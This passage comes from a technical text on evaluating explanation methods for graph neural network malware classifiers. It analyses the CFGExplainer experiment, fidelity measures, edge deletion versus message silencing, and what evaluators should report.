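Rathee and colleagues use "sparsity" for a different quantity, the entropy of the scores after rescaling them to add up to 1. The entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39 if four blocks have equal scores and 0 if one block has the entire score. This version needs no cut-off between important and unimportant blocks, but its scale is reversed, so a more concentrated explanation has a lower "sparsity".

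To avoid relying on a single subgraph size, the engineer can plot the target's accuracy on the subgraphs against the share of nodes kept and calculate the area under the curve. The area lies between 0 and 1, and is large if the target can recover the label from small subgraphs. For example, if accuracy rises in a straight line from 0 to 98% as the share goes from 0 to 1, the area is 0.49.

The area weights all subgraph sizes equally, so sizes from 0% to 20% of the nodes get only a fifth of the weight, although an analyst may read only the smallest subgraphs. Rathee and colleagues instead average their measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the graph, which gives small explanations much more weight.

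### The CFGExplainer experiment

Herath and colleagues tested CFGExplainer in 2022 on 1,056 control flow graphs, split equally among eleven malware families and one benign class. They wanted the executable files as well as the graphs so they could read the highlighted code, and this was the only dataset they could obtain with both. The family labels came from a majority vote of five antivirus scanners. The target classifier was 98% accurate on the full graphs.

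CFGExplainer was compared with GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and PGExplainer on the same trained target model. Each explainer produced subgraphs containing from 10% to 100% of a program's nodes, in steps of 10%, and the target model then classified them. The accuracies and areas in the table are averages over the twelve classes.

| Explainer | Accuracy on top 10% of nodes | Accuracy on top 20% of nodes | Area under the curve | Training time | Time per explanation |
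|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52.4% | 70.6% | 0.80 | 2 h 11 min | 3.9 min |
| GNNExplainer | 10.5% | 16.7% | 0.49 | none | 42.8 min |
| SubgraphX | 15.9% | 19.5% | 0.48 | none | 127.8 min |
| PGExplainer | 19.0% | 33.9% | 0.51 | 2 h 46 min | 6.4 min |

CFGExplainer's lead is large at both sizes. The published average for PGExplainer at 20% is 33.9%, but its twelve class results average 29.5%, so the lead is slightly larger than the published averages show. The other averages match their class results, apart from rounding and similarly small differences.

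The areas for the other three explainers are close to 0.49, the value for a straight line. Their subgraphs therefore became recognisable gradually as they grew, with no sign that the most useful blocks came first.

CFGExplainer has to train before it can explain anything, but even with training included, its total time falls below SubgraphX's by the second program and GNNExplainer's by the fourth. SubgraphX would need about 94 days on one machine to explain all 1,056 programs in the dataset at its reported speed, compared with about three days for CFGExplainer.

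The averages hide large differences between families:

| Class | CFGExplainer, top 10% | CFGExplainer, top 20% | CFGExplainer, area | Best other explainer, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swizzor | 69.4% | 96.4% | 0.91 | 54.2% |
| Bagle | 75.3% | 85.9% | 0.89 | 44.8% |
| Rbot | 65.0% | 76.7% | 0.83 | 31.7% |
| Zbot | 55.0% | 76.7% | 0.84 | 26.7% |
| Hupigon | 60.0% | 75.0% | 0.84 | 28.3% |
| Vundo | 53.3% | 74.2% | 0.80 | 25.0% |
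| Benign | 45.8% | 73.5% | 0.80 | 38.2% |
| Zlob | 38.2% | 70.8% | 0.80 | 23.9% |
| Ldpinch | 48.2% | 63.6% | 0.75 | 26.1% |
| Lmir | 50.0% | 58.3% | 0.73 | 21.7% |
| Bifrose | 37.8% | 50.7% | 0.76 | 23.6% |
| Sdbot | 31.7% | 45.0% | 0.66 | 21.7% |

For Swizzor, a fifth of the blocks is nearly always enough for the target to classify the program into the correct family. For Sdbot, the target misclassifies more than half of the subgraphs of this size, so an analyst has much less reason to start with the highlighted blocks. The evidence for Sdbot may be spread across more of the program, or the scorer may have ranked its blocks badly. Accuracy on the kept subgraphs can't distinguish these two possibilities.

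The area is a weak summary because it can hide differences at a given subgraph size. Vundo and Zlob both have an area of 0.80, but when the subgraphs contain 10% of the nodes, the target recognises 53% of the Vundo subgraphs and 38% of the Zlob ones.

Herath and colleagues state that CFGExplainer's subgraphs did as well as or better than the others' for every family, but their table contains an exception. For Vundo at 10% of the nodes, SubgraphX reached 66.7% accuracy and CFGExplainer reached 53.3%. SubgraphX's accuracy then fell to 16.7% at 20% of the nodes. This drop is so strange that the 66.7% figure may be an error, though the published average includes it.

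### Sufficiency without necessity

The experiment measures only whether the target classifier can recover the label from the subgraph. Herath and colleagues point out that their accuracy measure is comparable to the accuracy form of Fid−. For CFGExplainer's top 20% of nodes, that Fid− would be about 0.98 − 0.71 = 0.27. They leave a fuller evaluation of fidelity and sparsity to future work.

They don't report running the target on the other 80% of the blocks, so the results don't measure Fid+. Either part could be sufficient for the prediction if each contained a copy of the same telltale routine. An analyst who read only the highlighted copy would have found real evidence, but would be wrong to conclude that the prediction depends on that copy.

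The survey by Yuan and colleagues shows that an explainer can score well on sufficiency and poorly on necessity. They had seven explainers each keep 30% of the graph on a synthetic dataset where one of two small patterns determines a graph's class. PGExplainer had the best sufficiency score, with a Fid− of 0.02, but its necessity score, Fid+, was only 0.11, worse than the 0.49 from removing randomly chosen parts.

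Measuring Fid+ for CFGExplainer would take little extra work because the ranking already exists. The engineer only has to delete the top blocks instead of the bottom ones and run the target classifier once more for each subgraph size.

### No random ranking

The right baseline for the 70.6% is the target's accuracy on a random 20% of each program's blocks, which Herath and colleagues don't report. Guessing among twelve equally common classes is right 8.3% of the time, but the target could do better than that on random blocks, because any 20% of a program may contain some blocks typical of its family. The features that CFGExplainer's pruning leaves in deleted blocks could also help the target, whichever blocks the engineer keeps.

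The low scores of the other explainers don't fill this gap, because an explainer may do no better than chance. Yuan and colleagues included a random baseline, again keeping 30% of each graph. On all five of their graph-classification datasets, GNNExplainer's Fid+ was within 0.02 of the random baseline's, and on one it was lower. Its Fid− was better than random on all five, but usually by less than 0.1. Beating GNNExplainer on graph classification is therefore weak evidence of a good ranking.

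SubgraphX had the best Fid+ on all five datasets in the survey, which SubgraphX's developers wrote, but it did little better than GNNExplainer in the malware experiment. Graph size is a likely reason. The three text datasets average between 10 and 21 nodes per graph, so a tree search can examine a good share of the possible subgraphs. In a program with thousands of blocks, even a two-hour search covers almost none of the possible subgraphs.

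These accuracies come from the target itself, so the lack of a figure for how often the surrogate Θc agrees with the target matters less for them than for working out what went wrong with a family like Sdbot. If Θc often disagrees with the target on Sdbot programs, the engineer should check the surrogate's training first.

### Comparing node rankings with edge rankings

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges, but the experiment compares all four explainers at equal numbers of nodes. Comparing them this way requires a rule for converting edge scores into a selection of nodes, which Herath and colleagues don't give.

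The rule for converting edge scores into node scores can change the ranking of nodes. Rathee and colleagues divide each edge's score equally between its two nodes. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal count a node as important if at least one high-scoring edge touches it. Suppose one node has five edges that each score 0.3, and another has a single edge that scores 0.9. Under the first rule, the nodes receive 0.75 and 0.45, so the first ranks higher. Under the second rule, with a cut-off of 0.5, only the second node is important.

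Subgraphs with equal numbers of nodes can also have very different numbers of edges. For the largest program, an edge explainer whose best edges are scattered could cover the 1,470 blocks of a top-20% subgraph with 735 edges, no two of which share a block. CFGExplainer keeps every edge between the selected blocks, so if its 1,470 blocks are connected, the target receives at least 1,469 edges. Some of CFGExplainer's advantage could come from these extra edges. A fairer design would state the conversion rule and repeat the comparison at equal numbers of edges.

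### Which programs the accuracies cover

Herath and colleagues do not report any held-out programs for the target either, so the 98% may include programs it was trained on. The comparison may be unfair if the scorer was trained on the programs being explained, because the overlap could help CFGExplainer and PGExplainer, which learn from a collection of programs, but not GNNExplainer and SubgraphX, which start afresh with each program.

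The published accuracies appear not to be simple counts over all 88 programs in each class. For Hupigon, CFGExplainer's accuracy at 10% is exactly 60%, which would be 52.8 of 88 programs. All eight Hupigon accuracies are multiples of one-sixtieth, apart from rounding. Herath and colleagues may have averaged over smaller groups or evaluated a subset of the programs, which would make sense given SubgraphX's running time. If they used a subset, they don't say whether they kept it out of training.

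The figures for single families are rough because the samples are small. With 60 programs, an accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. At 20%, the gap between CFGExplainer and the best other explainer is larger than that for every class, and the smallest gap is 23 points, for Sdbot. But neighbouring families in the table could easily change order if the experiment were repeated.

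### Gradient methods on malware graphs

The three explainers compared with CFGExplainer all alter the graph and observe how the target classifier's output changes. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis* (Warmsley, Waagen and colleagues, 2022) compared explainers of this kind with gradient-based ones, also on a classifier of malware control flow graphs. The gradient-based methods needed less computation and did better on measures such as fidelity and sparsity.

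The choice of competitors in the CFGExplainer experiment looks weak. CFGExplainer beat three methods of the kind that Warmsley and colleagues found inferior, but it wasn't compared with any gradient method. Anyone with full access to the target classifier could easily add one, such as Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value.

More recent results on other tasks are consistent with this. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) deleted edges one at a time in the order of each explainer's ranking, then in random orders. Their "pertinence" score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order had lowered the target's output more than a random order had. A random ranking would score about 0.5, or somewhat less if there are ties, which count against the explainer.

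Across four task types, Input×Gradient's edge rankings averaged between 0.83 and 1.00, and GNNExplainer's between 0.48 and 0.60. Input×Gradient took about 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation, versus 0.9 to 2.7 seconds for GNNExplainer. Nerini and colleagues tested predictions about nodes and edges, not whole graphs, so their results are only indirect evidence about malware classifiers. But the results agree with the malware comparison and with GNNExplainer's near-random Fid+ in the survey by Yuan and colleagues.

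### Fidelity in the mixture-of-experts study

In a 2026 study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues used fidelity to compare versions of a classifier rather than explainers. They used 512 malicious and 319 benign programs from three datasets, each averaging more than 9,000 blocks per program. The classifier's router sets the weight of each of its six expert models for each program.

The most accurate of the five router versions tested selects the two most relevant experts for each program, and its training includes a penalty that discourages it from always using the same few. It reached 93.6% accuracy on held-out programs, compared with 89.1% for the best single-model classifiers.

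Shokouhinejad and colleagues explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then measured the label forms of Fid+ and Fid− at sparsity levels from 5% to 95%. The most accurate version also had the best combination of the two measures and the highest characterization score at every sparsity level. The version with two experts but no penalty came second. The results are plotted as curves without numerical values, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

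This experiment tests both necessity and sufficiency, unlike the CFGExplainer experiment. But it uses the same explainer on different target models, which makes the scores harder to compare. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) warns that scores based on raw outputs are unreliable across models, because models differ in their output scales and decision boundaries. Counting label changes avoids the problem of scale, but the counts still depend on each model's decision boundaries.

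One version of the classifier might label every incomplete program malicious. If it labels 38% of full programs benign, matching the benign share of this dataset, then Fid+ and Fid− are both 0.38 and the characterization score is 0.47, whichever edges the explainer selects. Another version might respond differently to incomplete programs and score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The study doesn't report scores for a random ranking on each version, which would show how much of each score comes from the classifier's response to deletion.

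## Correcting for the side effects of deleting parts of a graph

When an evaluator deletes blocks from a program and the target's prediction changes, the target may have lost evidence it was using. It may also be responding arbitrarily to a graph that is out of distribution, meaning unlike its training graphs. Fid+ and Fid− can't distinguish these two causes. Researchers have tried to eliminate the second cause by retraining the target on pruned graphs, deleting much less, and fine-tuning a copy of the target to handle graphs with missing parts. Separately, there is more than one way to remove an edge from a GNN's computation, and the choice can determine which explanation scores better.

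### How pruned graphs mislead the target

In a common dataset of molecules, an NO₂ group marks a molecule as mutagenic, so the correct explanation has only two bonds. To measure Fid−, the evaluator runs the target classifier on those two bonds alone. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* uses this example to show how much an explanation can differ from the whole molecules in the training data.

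*GInX-Eval* shows the effect on a classifier trained on such molecules. The classifier embedded correct fragments from toxic molecules closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones and labelled the fragments non-toxic, so Fid− counts these correct explanations as failures.

The sufficiency score can also reward wrong rankings. The same paper evaluates a ranking that puts the known correct edges first, a random ranking, and a reversed ranking that puts the correct edges last. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, the reversed ranking had by far the best sufficiency score. On the synthetic dataset where one of two small patterns determines the class, the random ranking scored best.

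These results don't prove that unfamiliar inputs are the cause, because the target might rely on edges other than the ones its designers consider correct. A cleaner test reverses the deletion order, removing the background first and the decisive pattern last. On synthetic graphs that contain either house-shaped or grid-shaped patterns, the target's accuracy fell even though these deletions left the patterns intact. After fine-tuning on pruned graphs, its accuracy stayed constant, so the missing background had caused the earlier fall.

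### Fine-tuning on pruned graphs

The remedy in *GInX-Eval* adapts a method called ROAR (remove and retrain), which other researchers had developed for images. The evaluator does the following:

1. Explain every training and test graph.
2. Delete the top 10% of edges from each graph.
3. Fine-tune the target on the pruned training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the pruned test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy.
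5. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on.

A high score means the deleted edges contained information that the fine-tuned model couldn't get elsewhere. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to accuracy lost early in the deletion. A fall of 40 percentage points adds 0.40 to EdgeRank if it happens as the first 10% of edges are deleted, but only 0.08 if it happens between 80% and 90%.

By this measure, PGExplainer, Integrated Gradients and several other explainers did no better than a random ranking. Gradient methods generally scored below GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. Warmsley and colleagues found the opposite on malware graphs, as did Nerini and colleagues on other tasks.

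Both results can be right, because fine-tuning changes what the test measures. In the earlier example, the target recognises Zbot by a decryption routine that always occurs together with a networking routine. Deleting the decryption routine makes the original target fail. A fine-tuned model can learn to use the networking routine instead, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the decryption routine appears unimportant. It is unimportant in the sense that the dataset contains a substitute for it, but the original target still relies on it.

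Scoring no better than a random ranking is also weak evidence against an explainer when the measure can barely separate a correct ranking from a random one. On every dataset but one, random rankings lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy about as much as the known correct rankings did. On the mutagenicity data, deleting a random half of the edges reduced accuracy only from about 91% to 85%.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain in *F-Fidelity* that retraining can also leak information, because the pattern of deletions may itself identify the class. If an explainer always selects blocks near the entry point in Zbot programs and near the exit in Zlob programs, the fine-tuned model can predict the family from the position of the gap. Its accuracy then stays high after the deletions even if the explainer found the right evidence.

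The fine-tuning took 24 to 291 seconds per removal level on graphs averaging at most about 100 nodes, and the evaluator has to repeat it for ten levels, several random seeds and every explainer. On malware, producing the explanations would take longer than the fine-tuning, because the method needs an explanation for every training program. At the speed Herath and colleagues reported for GNNExplainer, explaining their 1,056 programs would take about a month. *GInX-Eval* recommends the procedure as an occasional check on other measures.

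### Deleting a small random part

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* leaves the target alone and deletes less. Let $E_\alpha(S)$ be a random selection from the edges of S, in which each edge has probability α of being included. As before, f is the target's probability for the label in question. The robust versions of the two measures are

$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)\big], \qquad \text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f\big(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S)\big)\big]$$

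The experiments use α₁ = 0.1 for the robust Fid+, which means the evaluator deletes about 10% of the explanation's edges. They use α₂ = 0.9 for the robust Fid−, which means the evaluator keeps the whole explanation and deletes about 10% of the other edges. Both measures average over 50 random samples. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 deletes nothing, so every explanation scores zero.

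To test the measures, the researchers damaged known correct explanations by dropping correct edges and adding irrelevant ones. They correlated each measure with the number of edits separating an explanation from the correct one. The table shows the results for graph labels. GCN is the graph convolutional network described earlier, and GIN (graph isomorphism network) is a GNN that adds up the neighbours' vectors without weighting them by degree.

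| Data and target | Fid+ (ideal −1) | Robust Fid+ (ideal −1) | Fid− (ideal 1) | Robust Fid− (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns, GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Molecules, GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic patterns, GIN | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Molecules, GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

For the GCN on molecules, the ordinary measures were almost useless, but the robust ones put the explanations in the correct order. The method failed completely in one case, a node-classification dataset with a GIN target, where both the robust and the ordinary Fid+ ranked the explanations exactly backwards. The paper suggests that this GIN generalised poorly on the dataset, and deleting less can't help if the target is unreliable even on nearly complete graphs.

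Scores can be in the correct order and still be uninformative for a single program. In an earlier example, the probability of Zbot stayed at 0.9 if either of two blocks remained, and fell by 0.8, to 0.1, if both were deleted. If the evaluator instead deletes each block with a probability of 10%, both disappear in only 1% of samples, and the average fall is 0.008. There is about a 60% chance that 50 samples will include no fall.

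The robust Fid− has a similar limitation. If the explanation is the top 20% of a program's blocks and the evaluator deletes a tenth of the rest, 92% of the program remains. The target will often predict the same label whichever blocks the explainer selected. The metric can help rank explainers over many programs, but it can't show that the top 20% is sufficient on its own.

The method requires no training and tests the original classifier. With 50 samples for each measure and one run on the full graph, it takes 101 classifier runs per program at each explanation size, or about 107,000 for Herath and colleagues' 1,056 programs.

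### Fine-tuning once with random masks

Zheng and colleagues combine the two approaches. They copy the target and fine-tune the copy on training inputs from which they randomly delete up to a share β. Since these deletions don't depend on any explanation, the copy can't learn patterns in what a particular explainer deletes, and the same copy can be used for all explainers. They then calculate the robust measures on the copy, never deleting more than the share β used in fine-tuning.

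For an input with n elements and an explanation with s of them, the limits are

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha^+_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^- = \min\left(\alpha^-_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{n-s}\right)$$

In this notation, both α⁺ and α⁻ are shares of edges to delete. For example, suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, the explanation has 200 of them, the intended deletion rate is 50%, and β = 0.1. The Fid+ test deletes 100 explanation edges, which is exactly the limit. The Fid− test would delete 400 of the other 800 edges, but the limit reduces this to 100.

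The main experiments cover images, time series and text, so the evidence for graphs is indirect. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to good explanations and checked whether each measure ranked the noisier ones lower. For Grad-CAM explanations of CIFAR-100 images, the ideal correlation between the Fid+ scores and the noise-based order was −1. The correlation was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.20 for robust fidelity, −0.60 for the new method and 0.99 for retraining with ROAR, which therefore ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse order. In most of the other image and time-series tests, the new method's correlation was at or near −1. On text, ordinary fidelity worked about as well as the corrected versions because the text classifiers were robust to missing words.

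The limit on deletions may also help an engineer choose an explanation size. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the corrected Fid+ rises as the explanation grows to include all the most influential elements, and eventually falls as it grows further. Once the limit applies, the evaluator deletes the same number of elements from a larger set, so it is less likely to delete the influential ones. The proof assumes that the explainer ranks elements correctly by Shapley value and that elements fall into groups of equal influence. A real ranking of thousands of blocks won't meet these assumptions exactly, so a peak in the curve only suggests a suitable size.

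The main drawback is that the scores describe the copy rather than the original classifier. Random masking during training makes any single piece of evidence unreliable, so the copy may learn to rely on several pieces where the original relied on one. The evaluator can check how often the two models agree on full graphs, but they could predict the same labels from different evidence.

### Choosing among the remedies

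| Remedy | Model tested | Extra training | Model runs per program and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on pruned graphs | A different fine-tuned model for each explainer and size | About ten fine-tunings per explainer | 1 |
| Small random deletions | The original target | None | About 100 |
| Fine-tuning with random masks | One fine-tuned copy | One fine-tuning in total | About 100 with the same number of samples |

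A sensible first step is the robustness test that Zheng and colleagues recommend, which measures the target's accuracy as the evaluator deletes increasingly large random parts of the input. If a malware classifier still recognises most programs after a random 20% of their blocks are deleted, unfamiliar inputs probably don't distort Fid+ much for an explanation of that size. A sharp fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because random deletion removes evidence as well as making the input unfamiliar.

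If accuracy falls sharply, small random deletions are the best choice for questions about the original classifier, and a fine-tuned copy can provide a second check. As published, all three methods compare predictions with the true label, so an engineer should replace that label with the target classifier's original prediction, both in the scores and in any fine-tuning.

Other researchers have avoided deletion or made it less disruptive. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) evaluates an explanatory subgraph by its robustness to adversarial changes. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to fill deleted regions with plausible content. An equivalent for malware would have to generate plausible replacement code, which could itself contain evidence for a malware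 family.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal train new GNNs to concentrate on the nodes an explainer selected, then measure how much this improves accuracy on graphs chosen deliberately to differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. A large improvement suggests that the explainer found features that cause the label, not just features that accompany it in one dataset. But if the model being explained relies on an accidental pattern, a correct explanation should highlight that pattern and would score badly on this measure.

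### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish two ways to remove an edge, whereas the remedies so far assume that the term has one agreed meaning. In structural deletion, the evaluator takes the edge out of the graph, and the GNN recalculates everything that depends on the set of edges, including node degrees and attention weights. In message suppression, or silencing, the evaluator keeps the edge but sets its message to zero, and every other weight keeps its original value.

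In their example, a node v has three incoming edges, from a, b and c, in a layer that averages the incoming messages, so each message has a coefficient of 1/3. Deleting the edges from a and b leaves v with one incoming edge, and the coefficient of c's message becomes 1. If those edges are silenced instead, v still has three incoming edges and the coefficient stays at 1/3.

The choice can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose the messages from a, b and c are 3, 6 and 9:

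| Operation | Calculation | Value at v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3 + 6 + 9) / 3 | 6 |
| Delete the edges from a and b | 9 / 1 | 9 |
| Silence the edges from a and b | (0 + 0 + 9) / 3 | 3 |

Suppose the target predicts "malicious" whenever the value at v is above 5. Silencing the two edges then changes the label but deleting them doesn't, so an evaluator would call them necessary only if they tested by silencing.

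Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give identical results if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node vectors. First, adding a zero message must not change the combined value. A sum meets this condition, but a mean doesn't, because the zero still counts in the denominator. Second, the coefficients of the remaining messages must not depend on which other edges exist. A GIN that sums its messages with fixed coefficients meets both conditions. A GCN fails the second because its weights depend on node degrees, and a graph attention network fails it because the attention weights at each node must sum to 1.

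The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two violations can cancel out in specially constructed layers. When the layer sums its messages, the removed messages contribute nothing under either operation, so the two operations differ in the first layer only through the surviving messages.

### Ten of eleven cases

An explainer that alters edges also has to either delete or silence them. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients to produce two rankings for each graph, one based on deletion and one on silencing, and tested each ranking under both operations. In each test, they removed up to the top 50% of edges in steps of 10% and recorded how far the pre-softmax score for the originally predicted class fell. They summarised each test by the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that the top-ranked edges mattered more to the output under that operation.

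The experiments used nine graph-classification datasets with GIN, GCN and attention networks of two to five layers, and 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and network type. In all nine combinations with GIN, the two operations gave the same results to within 0.00001, as the proof implies. Excluding classifiers that had learned almost nothing left 11 combinations with GCN or attention networks.

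In 10 of the 11 combinations, the relative fidelity of the two rankings depended on the operation used for evaluation. In nine of these, each ranking had the larger area when evaluated with the operation it was based on. On one mutagenicity dataset with a GCN, for example, the deletion-based ranking led by 0.89 when the evaluator deleted edges, and the silencing-based ranking led by 0.22 when the evaluator silenced them. In the tenth, the silencing-based ranking led with both operations, but by 1.24 with silencing and only 0.11 with deletion. In the eleventh, which used a synthetic dataset, the interval around the estimated effect included zero.

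Measuring probabilities instead of raw class scores changed which combinations showed the effect, though the total was again 10 of 11. The main experiment treated each undirected edge as two directed edges and removed them separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated each pair as one unit, the effect appeared in all 11 combinations.

They also evaluated single rankings from GNNExplainer with both silencing and deletion. The areas differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. Silencing gave the larger area in five of these and deletion in two. They treat this part as exploratory because repeated runs of GNNExplainer often gave different rankings.

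The study shows that a difference in fidelity between two explainers may come from a mismatch between how an explainer built its ranking and how the evaluator tested it. It doesn't establish that either operation is correct, and it covers a limited range of models, with only three combinations involving attention networks, all on molecules.

### What this means for CFGExplainer

The target in *CFGExplainer* is a graph convolutional network, so deleting a block's edges and scaling down its embedding can give different results. CFGExplainer's pruning is structural deletion, because it deletes a block's edges and then recomputes the embeddings. During training, however, the surrogate only multiplies each block's embedding by its score after the last graph layer. A score near zero removes the block's own embedding from the input to Θc, but what the block passed to its neighbours remains in their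 embeddings.

The earlier row of three blocks, a–b–c, shows how much the results of these operations differ. Only block a has the feature 1, the trainable weight is 1, and the values are taken after two layers. The last column sums the three unrounded values, as a sum readout would.

| Operation on block b | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Delete its edges | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
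| Silence its edges | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Multiply its final embedding by zero | 0.42 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Deletion increases the sum because the weight on block a's own value rises from 1/2 to 1. Silencing leaves that weight at 1/2, so a's value halves in each layer. Multiplying b's embedding by zero doesn't affect the other two blocks, so c keeps the feature that reached it through b.

The effect can be large when the engineer removes most of a program. In the standard layer, a block with four incoming edges and a self-edge has degree 5, so it keeps 1/5 of its own value in each layer. If pruning deletes three of the incoming edges, its degree falls to 2 and it keeps 1/2. Over three layers, the share of its original features it keeps rises from 0.8% to 12.5%, ignoring the trained weights and anything that returns through neighbours. This reweighting of the surviving blocks may cause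 some of the change in the target's output after pruning.

The scorer therefore learns under a different kind of removal from the one used to measure the published accuracies. Rescoring after each round reduces this mismatch but doesn't eliminate it, because the scorer learned only from complete programs. Di Mauro and colleagues' results suggest that such a mismatch could lower CFGExplainer's fidelity, although they tested edge rankings, not a learned node scorer.

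The mismatch could also affect the explainers that CFGExplainer is compared with. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, the PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer applies its mask to messages after normalisation, which corresponds to silencing. An engineer who repeats the comparison with that version and evaluates it only by deletion may underestimate GNNExplainer.

Deletion is the more natural choice for most malware analysis because the analyst wants to know whether the target would still predict Zbot without certain code. Silencing suits questions about the target's internal workings, such as whether information from a decryption loop influenced the blocks after it. However, silencing can still produce combinations of internal values that never occurred in training. If the question doesn't clearly favor either method, the engineer can evaluate the ranking with both and report both results.

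### Measures that disagree

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show that the problem extends beyond these two operations. They describe sufficiency as the average change in the target's output when the evaluator alters the part of the graph outside the explanation, and necessity as the average change when the evaluator alters the explanation. Existing measures fit this description but differ in how they measure the change and which alterations they allow.

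They prove that, for some targets and graphs, the same explanation can score anywhere from the lowest possible value to the highest, depending on which alterations are used to calculate the score. A bank or software vendor could exploit this by reporting a high score without stating how it was calculated.

Their experiment is weaker evidence than their proof that the measures aren't interchangeable. It compares explanations from three GNNs that produce their own explanations, using two sets of allowed alterations. The first set allows only deleting a fixed number of edges outside the explanation. The second also allows replacing the part of the graph outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. On a scale of 0 to 100, the top two models scored 81 and 78 with the first set, and 82 and 84 with the second, so their order reversed. Scores varied by 1 to 3 points between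 runs, so the reversal could be chance.

Azzolin and colleagues also found that both the ordinary and the robust Fid+ fail to penalise irrelevant edges in an explanation. Suppose five edges matter to the target. One explanation contains those five plus five irrelevant edges, and another contains the same five plus 95 irrelevant edges. Deleting either explanation removes all five important edges, so both get the same ordinary Fid+. The robust Fid+ deletes each important edge with 10% probability, so the chance of deleting at least one is 41% whatever the size of the explanation.

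The test of the robust measures described earlier couldn't reveal this defect because its correlations were calculated across explanations with the same rate of added irrelevant edges. Only the number of missing correct edges varied.

The proposed correction deletes a fixed number of edges from each explanation. If an explanation contains five important edges, deleting two edges at random has a 78% chance of removing at least one important edge when the explanation has ten edges, and a 10% chance when it has 100. Azzolin and colleagues set the number of deletions in proportion to the average graph size in the dataset, so that it doesn't depend on the individual graph or explanation. In their test, expanding an explanation from the top 30% to the top 90% of edges lowered the corrected necessity score from 54 to 34, while the robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21.

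Even a perfect score may not be desirable. Azzolin and colleagues prove that perfectly faithful explanations are completely uninformative for ordinary GNNs that never give two different inputs the same embedding. Such a network responds to every detail of its input, so an explanation that leaves anything out cannot be perfectly faithful. A short list of blocks for an analyst therefore loses some fidelity.

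### What to report

A fidelity score is interpretable only if the reader knows how the evaluator produced it. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend stating the intervention, the output measured, the target label and the unit removed. The size of the explanation and a random baseline are just as important, for the reasons given in the previous section. For an evaluation of CFGExplainer, the details could look like this:

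| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Deletion or silencing, the treatment of node features, and whether the model is the original target or a fine-tuned copy | Original target; block's edges deleted, its features set to zero and all degrees recalculated |
| Output measured | Label, probability or raw class score | Share of labels that change, and average fall in probability |
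| Target label | True label or original prediction, and whether it stays fixed | The target's prediction on the full program, fixed before any deletion |
| Unit removed | Node, directed edge or undirected edge | Basic block, with all its incoming and outgoing edges |
| Size | Share and number of units in the explanation | Top 10%, 20% and 30% of real blocks, with the number of blocks and edges at each size |
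| Random baseline | How the evaluator chose the random explanations, and how many | 20 random selections with the same number of blocks, evaluated in the same way |

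## Testing whether the scores reflect the classifier or only pass on its label

A surrogate can reproduce the target's label without finding the evidence the target used. In the worst case, the scorer predicts the label by itself and passes it to Θc through its scores. This failure, called label encoding, can produce a very accurate surrogate whose scores are worthless as explanations.

### Surrogate agreement on held-out programs

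To measure surrogate agreement, the engineer computes the embeddings Z of each held-out program, gives them to both the target's Φc and the surrogate, and counts how often the labels match. Low agreement means the surrogate can't explain many of the target's predictions, but high agreement is harder to interpret. Even if the labels match for all 18 held-out programs in a family, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

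A surrogate may also agree with the target simply because both are accurate. The malware classifier of Herath and colleagues is 98% accurate, so a second classifier that always predicted the true family would agree with it on 98% of programs, even if it had never been fitted to the target. The agreement reported for ProvExplainer's decision trees, which do imitate their targets, is lower, at roughly 95%. The programs that the target misclassifies are more informative, because only a surrogate that has learned how the target classifies programs will repeat its mistakes. Only about 21 of the 1,056 programs would be misclassified, so the engineer should pool them across the rounds of cross-validation.

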